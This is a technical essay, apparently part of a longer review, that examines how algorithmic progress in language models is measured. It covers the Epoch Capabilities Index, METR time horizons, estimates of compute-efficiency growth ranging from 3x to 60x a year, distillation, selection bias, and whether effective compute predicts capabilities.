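*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) rates each model on four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the ECI, because the data included human test-takers, who find ARC-AGI easy and GPQA nearly impossible, and no single scale can fit both them and the models. The data were also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores filled in. Repeated fits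 agreed on what the four abilities were only after the researchers built in assumptions, such as that new releases usually improve on old ones. If four is the right number of abilities, each model has four values of effective compute.

### Do the steps on the scale have equal size?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the index describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis denies that the data can establish this. The size of a step comes from the assumed S-shaped curve, and other curves fit about as well. Epoch AI tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve.

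Lewis considers that the lesser problem, since the overall results look much the same with either curve. It also doesn't affect A, for the reason given above, as long as models keep their order. The more serious objection is that benchmark designers choose tests that separate the models available at the time. After reasoning models appeared in 2024, designers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. By Lewis's rough calculation, benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the new tests suit the new models, the index gives more weight to the skills those models have, and progress seems to speed up.

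A tilt can change the order of models, and then A changes too. Suppose two models tie at 145 ECI points, and Epoch AI adds several hard coding benchmarks that lift one of them to 150. The better coder's multiplier then grows by a factor of about 2.2 relative to the other's, even though neither model was retrained. This uses the slope from Cunningham and colleagues, about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute.

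It is unclear whether this happened in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all sped up, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's explanation is that developers aimed their reinforcement learning at programming and mathematics but not at WeirdML, which allows five attempts and no outside tools. Lewis's explanation is that the benchmarks changed. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, because steeper slopes would also appear if the new benchmarks were more precise and the index had correctly accounted for that. On either explanation, the speed of progress depends on the test. Separate indexes by subject can't settle the question, because Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* rescales its mathematics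 and software indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

### Time horizon as a scale

Lewis shows that METR's time horizon is close to a relabeling of the number of tasks a model solves, although being measured in hours makes it look more concrete. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly six more percentage points of tasks solved. To calculate the horizon, METR measures how long people take on each task, fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of that time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

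Treating capability as proportional to hours gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes, so that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them, so steady growth in ability would appear as exponential growth in hours. Less able testers would also take longer on every task, by about the same factor. None of this affects A, because it doesn't change the order of the models.

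Lewis's other example does affect it. Editing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeds at all the short tasks it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The edited model does strictly better on the tasks but gets a lower time horizon, and therefore a lower multiplier.

A multiplier calculated from the time horizon can differ from one calculated from the ECI. The Rosetta Stone paper fitted a straight line between its capability score and the logarithm of the horizon, and the line explained 85% of the variation. If every model lay on the line, the two measures would rank all models identically and give the same A, but they differ for models off the line. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that a doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5 ECI points. That is equivalent to about 2.2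 times the compute, so a model whose horizon is twice what its ECI predicts has a multiplier about 2.2 times as high when calculated from the horizon as when calculated from the ECI. Uncertainty about the horizon matters more. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, translates into a range of about 16-fold in A.

Published yearly rates also differ. The compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell about 2.5× a year, while estimates from the ECI center on 6×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a third measure, an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. These studies also differ in method and in the models they compare, so the gap between 2.5× and 60× isn't all due to the measure of capability.

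### Apples, oranges and pears

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent writer on AI forums, objects to multiplying one year's gain by the next. If a farm starts with one crate each of apples, oranges and pears, then grows ten times as many apples in 2022, ten times as many oranges in 2023 and ten times as many pears in 2024, its harvest goes from three crates to thirty. That is a tenfold increase, whereas multiplying the yearly gains would give 1,000-fold.

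Algorithmic progress could work the same way. Suppose a new recipe saves 10× compute on predicting text, the next year's saves 10× on following instructions, and the one after that saves 10× on mathematics, and none of them helps with the other two tasks. The old algorithm would need 10× the compute to match the latest model on each of the three tests, but multiplying the yearly savings gives 1,000×. Using the same test for all three years avoids this mistake, but that is hard in practice because tests become less useful as models improve. The ECI exists partly to get around this problem.

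Nesov thinks the problem is large. Nesov's examples are filtering the training text, which can stop helping in larger runs, and training aimed at today's benchmarks, which may be irrelevant to tomorrow's. For progress that did accumulate, Nesov cites the paper that introduced Mamba, a rival to the transformer. The paper compared the loss of the original transformer and an improved one trained on the same text. Nesov reads the results as showing that six years of improvements cut the compute needed by about 5× in total, or 1.3× a year, though the comparison left out mixture of experts.

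A reply in the same discussion accepted the principle but questioned the size of the effect. It pointed out that transformers still beat LSTMs in larger runs, and that a smoother activation function and a better balance between parameters and text still help. It also cited three direct comparisons in the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, none of which included most gains from post-training. Two showed savings of about 4× a year, although one covered little more than a year. The third showed slower savings, but still faster than in Nesov's example.

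Nesov's logic is sound, but the counterexamples show that some gains accumulate for more than a year at close to the usual rate. Three comparisons are too few to tell what share of progress accumulates. The objection is also strongest for the gains that vary most by test. An improvement to the network's design usually lowers loss on nearly everything, while the post-training techniques above often helped with one kind of task.

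### Savings that never reach the best model

Distillation raises measured efficiency without raising the highest capability developers can reach, as the DistilBERT example showed. Davidson and colleagues give a case closer to current practice. Researchers trained Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests with about a tenth of the training compute, though ChatGPT's compute is a guess and the true ratio could be anywhere from 4× to 24×. The saving is real for somebody who wants another ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how to build the next, more capable GPT.

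Rosetta Stone estimated a compute saving of about 6× a year without distilled models and about 5× with them, which suggests that distillation isn't the main reason the estimates are high. But companies often don't disclose how they trained a model, so some distilled models probably remained in the data meant to exclude them. Rosetta Stone says that even o3, a leading model at its release, might have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

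Data aimed at a benchmark inflates A in a different way. Suppose a developer adds thousands of problems that resemble a certain mathematics test, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP now gets the score that used to take 10^26, a multiplier of 100 on that test. If the model has learned mathematics, the gain is real, at least for mathematics. If it has learned the style of the questions, it is no better at anything else, and giving the same problems to the largest model won't make that model more capable either. The score alone isn't enough to tell which it has learned. Epoch AI's newsletter treats benchmark-targeting as a reason to be only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models do generalize to some extent.

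The MIRI estimate of 60× a year is probably the most exposed to both effects, because it follows the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute, and such models are the most likely to have learned from a better one. The forum version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, acknowledges that later models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks or seen the questions. The estimate measures how fast models trained with less compute catch up with those trained with more. A forecaster who wants to know when the best model will cross a threshold needs the rate at which new recipes improve the largest runs, which may be much slower.

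## Can the data separate better algorithms from more compute?

The data can only roughly separate better algorithms from more compute, because developers improved their algorithms and increased their compute at the same time. The record of released models fits slow algorithmic progress with large returns to compute about as well as fast progress with small returns. Published estimates of A's growth therefore range from about 3× to 60× a year. Several sources give a figure near 3×, but some repeat one study's estimate and others measure different things.

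### Two ways to estimate A from released models

For a released model, researchers outside the AI companies usually have the release date, test scores and a rough estimate of training compute. They turn these into a growth rate for A in two main ways.

One way is to fix a level of capability and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. If that fell from 10^25 FLOP one January to 10^24 the next, A grew tenfold that year. The method needs no theory of how capability depends on compute, but few models land on any given level, and the answer depends on the level. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) applied this method at the levels of three language models. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months at GPT-2's and every 6.9 months at Gopher's, so A grew 1.7×, 4.1× and 3.3× a year, respectively.

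Tracking the model that used the least compute also favors models whose compute estimates are too low. Suppose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest of 30 estimates will then be about 2.3 times lower, on average, than the lowest of three, even if all the models used the same compute. As companies release more models, A will seem to grow for this reason alone.

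The other way is to fit a formula relating capability, compute and date to all the models at once, including those whose score no other model matches. The yearly growth of A, in powers of ten, is then the capability that models gain each year at fixed compute divided by the capability they gain from ten times the compute. If models gain 5 points a year at fixed compute and 10 points from ten times the compute, a year of algorithmic progress is worth half a power of ten, or about 3.2× the compute. If ten times the compute actually adds only 5 points, the same year is worth 10×. The estimate therefore depends on measuring the slope of capability against compute accurately.

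### A formula fitted to 231 language models

The usual figure of 3× a year comes from the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted. Their data covered 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, which they or others had tested on three standard collections of text. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, in which the loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D increase. They then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow with the calendar:

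effective N = N × e^(n × t)

effective D = D × e^(d × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are growth rates to be estimated. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the efficiency multiplier A grows at the rate n + d.

This formula makes the strong assumptions that algorithmic progress is a smooth exponential, that every lab has equally good algorithms on any given date, and that a better algorithm saves the same share of N and D in small and large runs. With those assumptions, Ho and colleagues estimated that A doubles every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which most people round to 3×.

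Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the formula by repeatedly fitting each one to all the models but one and predicting the one left out. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out results. Versions in which the scaling exponents change over time, so that savings depend on scale, explained between 88% and 91%, so the data barely distinguished two accounts of progress that lead to very different forecasts.

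Such accounts can differ widely on how much compute the switch to transformers saved. Ho and colleagues added a term for transformers to their formula and estimated a saving of 6.6× at 10^22 FLOP, with an interval from 3.2× to 28×. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their experiments to about the same scale and got 352×.

Ho and colleagues also could not separate the formula's two growth rates, n and d. When they refitted the formula to resampled data, n fell whenever d rose, and neither differed significantly from zero. The combined rate was positive in about 95% of the refits. Epoch AI adds that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gains from text to parameters, while the combined rate stayed much the same. The data determined the combined rate but not its split between n and d, and dividing progress between A and T raises the same difficulty.

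### Two histories with the same past

Suppose the best model gains 10 points of capability every year while T grows 4× a year. Suppose also, as in the earlier example of 30 models, that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, gaining k points from each tenfold increase in E. The yearly gain is then

10 = k × (log₁₀ of T's yearly growth + log₁₀ of A's yearly growth)

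T's growth contributes log₁₀(4), or 0.60. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and the growth of A, so for any growth of A there is a k that fits.

| Yearly growth of A | Points per tenfold increase in E | Points a year while T grows 4× | Points a year if T stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no progress) | 16.6 | 10 | 0 |
| 3× | 9.3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 10× | 6.2 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 60× | 4.2 | 10 | 7.5 |

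Each row fits the past perfectly, and another year of steady scaling would not help to choose between them. If compute stops growing, however, the 3× row predicts 4.4 points a year and the 10× row predicts 6.2, about 40% more. Ho and colleagues list the difficulty of separating algorithms from compute among their limitations, since developers have historically introduced new algorithms and larger runs together.

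Economists met this problem decades ago when they tried to measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines and whether new technology favors one over the other. If firms use more machines per worker as wages rise, the cause could be easy substitution or technology that favors machines. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that no time series of output, inputs and the inputs' marginal products can separate the two. Economists also need wages or machine prices to change for reasons unrelated to the direction of technical change. In AI, this would mean a change in T unrelated to the quality of algorithms.

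Comparing models that share a recipe but differ in size comes close to separating better algorithms from more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured how much capability rose with compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models per generation. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units on the paper's scale. The paper also found that the best models gained about 0.30 units a year beyond what compute explained, which is about as much as a 6× increase in compute would add (10^(0.30/0.39) ≈ 6).

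This is a better design than fitting one line through all the data, but it relies on only twelve models from one company. The first two generations gave estimates of 5× and 4× a year. The third, Llama 3.1, gained much less from extra compute and gave an estimate of 20×. The researchers were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also tried two methods that don't hold the recipe fixed. When they estimated the slope from all models together and ignored release dates, improvements that arrived alongside compute were attributed to it, and A grew only 2.7× a year. When they fitted compute and release date in a single regression, A grew 20× a year. Both calculations used the same scores, so the sevenfold difference comes from how each method divides the shared growth between compute and algorithms.

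### When companies choose their own compute

Models released at about the same time by different companies also vary in compute, and a formula like Ho and colleagues' relies mainly on that variation to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. But companies may choose how much compute to use after learning from smaller experiments how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this can make the estimate of algorithmic progress too high or too low.

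Suppose the 3× row of the table is correct, so a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9.3 points. Two companies release models in the same month, and one uses ten times as much compute as the other. If the larger company's recipe is also twice as efficient, its model scores 9.3 + 2.8 = 12.1 points higher. An analyst who assumes that both companies have the same algorithms concludes that a tenfold increase in compute adds 12.1 points. To explain a gain of 10 points a year, the analyst needs A to grow only 1.7× a year.

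If the smaller company has the better recipe, the larger model's lead shrinks to 6.5 points. The analyst then concludes that A grows nearly 9× a year, although it actually grows 3× a year in both cases.

According to Whitfill, companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make published estimates too low. But a company with better algorithms may have no reason to scale up if it is already ahead, which would make the estimates too high. Whitfill's example is Anthropic beating xAI with a modest amount of data. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which case is more common.

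Whitfill simulated progress at a true rate of 45% a year to see how large the bias could be, using the release years and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. The estimated rate was 16.5% when dataset size and hidden algorithmic quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much hidden quality varies between companies, which Whitfill had to assume.

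Whitfill also found a hint that Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7× a year is too high. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent on training text is about 0.37, but their formula gave about 0.04. Their method divides by this exponent, so a value nine times too small would make the exponential growth rate nine times too large. Dividing that rate by nine would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.1×.

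Whitfill called this very much a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had also noticed the gap and suspected that the range of their data caused it. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart because their slopes are similar.

Epoch AI, where Ho works, accepted the criticism, and its newsletter called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, though fixing it changed little. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued in a joint article, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

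Epoch AI still thinks A grows severalfold a year, partly because gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute. From the scores of other GPT models, Epoch AI calculated that this gap implies growth of 2× to 5× a year. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a full ninefold correction, under which A would not even have doubled in the five years between the two models. The comparison is less useful for checking Ho and colleagues' exact figure, because gpt-oss-20b also benefited from post-training, which their formula leaves out.

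A newer study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), drops the assumption that all companies are equally good at using compute. It fits the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a separate term for each major developer. It estimates that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even within one company, after adjusting for release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th.

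Progress shared by all developers was 7.5× between the first period in the data, centered on spring 2023, and the last, centered on late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. Mertens and colleagues also found that developers with larger models seemed to be less efficient, a pattern that makes estimates too high, but the result was not statistically significant.

The developer terms remove only advantages that stay constant. If a company improves faster than its rivals, or saves its best recipe for its biggest run, the regression still overstates the effect of compute.

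### How wide the estimates are

The table collects the main estimates. Where a study reports a doubling time or a total gain, the table gives the equivalent yearly rate.

| Source | Method | Yearly growth of A | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Formula, loss on standard texts | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| The same study, with Epoch AI's updated data | Formula, loss on standard texts | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
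| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Formula | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Slope from all models, dates ignored | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
| The same paper | Slope from Llama models | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
| The same paper | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| The same paper | Fixed levels of capability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across levels |
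| Scher, for MIRI (December 2025) | Fixed levels of capability | 16× (median); best guess 20× | 2× to 200× (80%, for the best guess) |
| Mertens and colleagues (February 2026) | Formula with developer terms, MMLU-Pro | about 3.5× | none for the yearly rate |
| Ho, for Epoch AI (February 2026) | Judgment, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

An 80% interval is narrower than a 95% interval for the same evidence, so the last column understates how uncertain Scher and Ho are. The statistical intervals also assume that the formula is right. The 2.7× and 20× estimates come from the same paper, but their intervals don't overlap, so at least one interval omits a source of error larger than its own width.

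Older figures also stay in use after researchers revise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2× to 6× a year. That range matches Ho and colleagues' original interval, but Epoch AI's updated data raised the top of the interval about tenfold.

### Freak results, and the difference between catching up and moving ahead

Some of the fixed-level estimates are absurd, such as the 244-million-fold yearly growth that GPT-5 and Grok 4 seem to imply. Researchers calculate a yearly rate by raising the compute ratio between two models to the power of 12 divided by the number of months between them. This treats every difference between the companies as progress by the whole field, but much of the difference between GPT-5 and Grok 4 came from strategy. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to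 focus on post-training a smaller model.

Scher's study for MIRI, the source of the 60× figure, has a milder version of this problem. At one level of capability, the compute needed seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. The trend line covered less than seven months, so converting it to an annual rate nearly doubled every difference between companies on a log scale. Extreme results like this affect the median across levels less than the weighted average, which is why Scher's median is 16× and the weighted average is nearly 60×.

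Even a sensible fixed-level estimate of algorithmic progress measures only catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. It does not measure frontier progress, which is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the most capable models.

Suppose the best model of 2024 took 10^26 FLOP to train, and a rival matched it in 2025 with 10^25. Catch-up progress was 10×. To measure frontier progress, somebody would have to train a model with the 2025 recipe and 10^26 FLOP. If the rival had found a generally better way to train, this larger run would perform like a 10^27 run of the old recipe, and frontier progress would also be 10×. But if the rival had trained on the leader's outputs, the larger run might be no better than the leader's model, and frontier progress would be close to 1×.

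Catching up is usually easier than leading because followers know the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's model. It also looks faster when the first model to reach a level used more compute than it needed. Critics suspected that Scher's results depended largely on two such models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, so they explain only part of the speed.

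Mertens and colleagues' data show progress from both better algorithms and more compute. Among major developers, the least compute that reached a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and when they included small developers it fell almost 8,000-fold. The progress shared by all developers was only 7.5× over a similar period. The compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attributed 88% of the latest top model's performance to compute. By their account, better algorithms mostly reduced the compute needed to match performance that earlier models had already reached. The 88% share depends on their estimate of how steeply performance rises with compute, though, and it would be too high if the companies with the most compute also had the best training methods for large runs.

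Catch-up progress and frontier progress are equally real, but they matter for different questions. *The Closing Window* is about governments that want to stop anyone from training dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters of chips, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one. If such a model needs 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement falls to 10^23 in about 6.3 years at 3× a year, but in 1.7 years at 60×. Forecasters need the frontier rate, which none of the fixed-level estimates measures.

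### Do several estimates near 3× confirm one another?

Epoch AI argues in its newsletter that different methods all point to fast progress, and doubts that this is a coincidence. This is a reasonable argument that A grows by more than a few percent a year, but a much weaker one that it grows by 3×.

Some of the agreement between estimates comes from repeating the same figure. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies 1.5× for better hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms to get about 10× a year in effective compute. Its 3× for algorithms and the 3× in Ho and colleagues' paper are not two separate measurements. Anthropic's safety policy also gives 3×, for post-training, but Epoch AI notes that this is an informal estimate given without reasoning. The measurements are not fully independent either. Ho led both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, and Scher took most estimates of training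 compute from Epoch AI's database, so an error in the database would affect several rows of the table.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examines three seemingly independent figures: Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, and an estimate of 3× a year from falling prices. All three imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. But the post's author, who admits to having no experience training language models, thinks they describe "three totally different stories".

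Following Gundlach and colleagues, the author attributes most of Ho and colleagues' figure to a few old algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The author estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the better balance between parameters and text, total less than 10×, or about 30% a year.

Amodei's figure seems to include some gains that other people count as compute. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time. It buys more chips, they are harder to coordinate, and the rate drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. Someone inside the company could fairly call this a 1.5× gain in efficiency. But T already rises when the chips do more arithmetic, so anyone who multiplies the 1.5× by the growth in T counts the same gain twice. The author also notes that 4× a year for seven years would be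 about 16,000×, which seems far too much for algorithms alone. Amodei was guessing at the current rate, however, and said that an earlier estimate was about 1.7×, so the total could be much smaller. (The author considers this reply and still thinks Amodei's view implies at least 3,000×.)

The estimate from prices starts with what customers pay for a given quality of answer. The researchers looked only at open models, which many companies can sell, so that changes in profit margins would matter less. They then divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall in price mostly reflects the compute needed to run a model, whereas A concerns the compute needed to train one. A company that trains a huge model and distills it into a small one can cut the price of an answer tenfold without finding a way to reach that quality from scratch with less compute. The author thinks distillation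 explains most of the fall in prices.

As a check, the post compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small modern model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years, or about 2.5× a year, close to the usual figures. The author suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6×, better learning algorithms for 5×, better use of the chips for 2.5× and better data for 8×. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600. Only the 5× and the 8× reduce the number of FLOP, so if the guesses are roughly right, A grew about 1.7× a year. The familiar total would then come partly from mixing hardware gains with algorithmic ones.

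The critique shows that the three matching numbers don't confirm each other, since only Ho and colleagues' figure estimates A in the sense used here. It doesn't show that the rate is low, because its breakdown is quick and informal, and the author acknowledges that better data raises training efficiency by an unknown amount. Ho has also moved up from 3× and now guesses 10× a year once post-training is included.

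The difference between 3× and 10× can change what a model predicts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human researchers. In the model, this requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do them with less compute. Tadepalli takes the rate at which compute needs fall from the existing literature, including Ho and colleagues. However, Ho and colleagues studied training, while the model concerns the compute needed to run AI researchers. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

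## Has effective compute predicted capabilities before they were seen?

Effective compute has only partly predicted capabilities before they were seen. Training compute has predicted well how larger runs of the same recipe would perform, but it was badly wrong about GPT-5, which used less compute than its predecessor and did better. Effective compute easily accounts for GPT-5's score once it is known. A forecaster who had measured how much reasoning training improved an earlier model could have come close in advance, though the forecast depends on which model it starts from. So far, effective compute has not clearly predicted capabilities better than a straight line through past scores.

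To count as an explanation, effective compute has to predict better than both that line and a forecast from training compute alone. The comparison must use results that nobody used to fit the forecast, and the forecaster has to fix A before seeing the new score. Training compute alone is effective compute with A fixed at 1, so effective compute will always fit past data at least as well, and a good fit is no reason to prefer it.

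### Larger runs of the same recipe

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known successful prediction. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It fitted a power law to their losses on a private collection of code, then extended the curve to GPT-4's size and accurately predicted the final loss. Before training finished, OpenAI also recorded a prediction of GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems.

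Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. A multiple-choice score depends on the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer, but the loss doesn't. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, but 18 points on individual tasks.

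*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes a version of OpenAI's method that uses less compute. The researchers trained a "ladder" of small models and used it to predict how two much larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight tasks. On four tasks, the predictions were within 2 points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, and scores also fluctuated between neighboring snapshots of the same training run.

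The GPT-4 and ladder forecasts hold the recipe fixed, so they test the curve F but not A. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compares recipes across about 100 public models. Within a family of models, capability rose smoothly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. A later example is DeepSeek-V3, which performed at the frontier. Josephson notes that its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

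Without using compute, Ruan and colleagues showed that a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks predict its scores on harder tasks, such as GPT-4's performance as an agent. They also converted capability scores into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match them. This is a form of effective compute, but it adds nothing to the predictions because they calculated it from the scores.

### Why steady growth hides the difference

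Suppose that T grows 4× a year, A grows 3× a year, and the time horizon doubles every 7 months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025. The logarithm of the time horizon then forms a straight line when plotted against the date, log T or log E, because all three increase at constant rates. Extending any of these lines gives the same forecast, that the horizon will double again in 7 months. The forecasts differ only if one of the growth rates changes.

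| Forecast based on | Doubling time if nothing changes | If T's growth falls to 2× a year | If A's growth rises to 9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Training compute alone | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| Effective compute | 7 months | about 10 months | about 5 months |

The last column helps only a forecaster who learns that A is growing faster from something other than the time horizon. The same problem stops researchers from separating algorithms and compute in past data.

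Few people have directly compared compute with rival predictors of capabilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared forecasts based on training compute with forecasts based on release date, both directly and through an intermediate score for general ability. The researchers chose release date for their own predictions, with chatbot ratings as the intermediate score. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by the beginning of 2026. The best published score then was about 81%, so their forecast, which didn't use compute, was about 6 points too high on this one benchmark.

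### A forecast that depends on compute slowing down

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what should happen to the time horizon if compute growth slows. They start from C = F(A × T), with the time horizon as C, and assume nothing about F except that it is smooth. It follows that

growth of C = k × (growth of T + growth of A)

where k is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the recipe stays the same. Since A is still free in this equation, the forecast gets its content from a second assumption, borrowed from the economics of research:

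growth of A is proportional to R^λ / A^β

Here R is the compute a developer spends on experiments, λ measures how much more experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If R grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at the point where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. (If A grew more slowly than that, the fraction would rise and speed it up.) So A grows at λ/β times the rate of R. If developers also split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, T and R grow at one common rate g, and

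growth of C = k × (1 + λ/β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues argue that k has been constant, because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of the time horizon. When their model also includes the number of human researchers, and that number keeps growing at its recent pace, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead.

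They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The formula puts a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further off and more of the growth needed to reach it falls in the slow period.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizon against training compute for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose members share a recipe. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too little text for their size. They estimated this slope, k, at about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. The evidence comes from only two families, and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks.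 Whitfill and colleagues also note that any theory with a constant k would pass the same test. The points level off slightly at the top, and when they allowed for that, their estimate of the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

Even if this forecast comes true, it will give little support to effective compute over training compute alone. A has dropped out of the final formula, which just multiplies future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, so the same forecast can be made without considering algorithmic progress. A would explain why the horizon rose about tenfold for each tenfold increase in OpenAI's compute, when k implies only 2.8×. But Whitfill and colleagues calculate A's growth as the part of horizon growth that compute leaves unexplained, so the gap can't be used to test that explanation.

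The forecast would fail if compute growth slowed for a year or more and the time horizon kept doubling at its old pace. No such slowdown has happened. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, although those figures may include the cost of serving customers.

It would also fail if the horizon sped up and compute growth didn't, and there is some evidence of this. A steady horizon trend was already doubtful, since METR had noted a possible change in doubling time from 7 months to 4 in 2024. Stronger evidence comes from METR's report that Anthropic's pace had doubled. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) explains that growth in the company's training compute did not speed up with it.

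This counts against Whitfill and colleagues' model but doesn't quite refute it. METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal capability index, and the formula needs growth in both training and experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues also said that their model would stop applying once AI could drive its own improvement without more compute. METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up. If so, the assumption that research depends only on compute is wrong, but this does not refute C = F(A × T), which allows A to grow faster.

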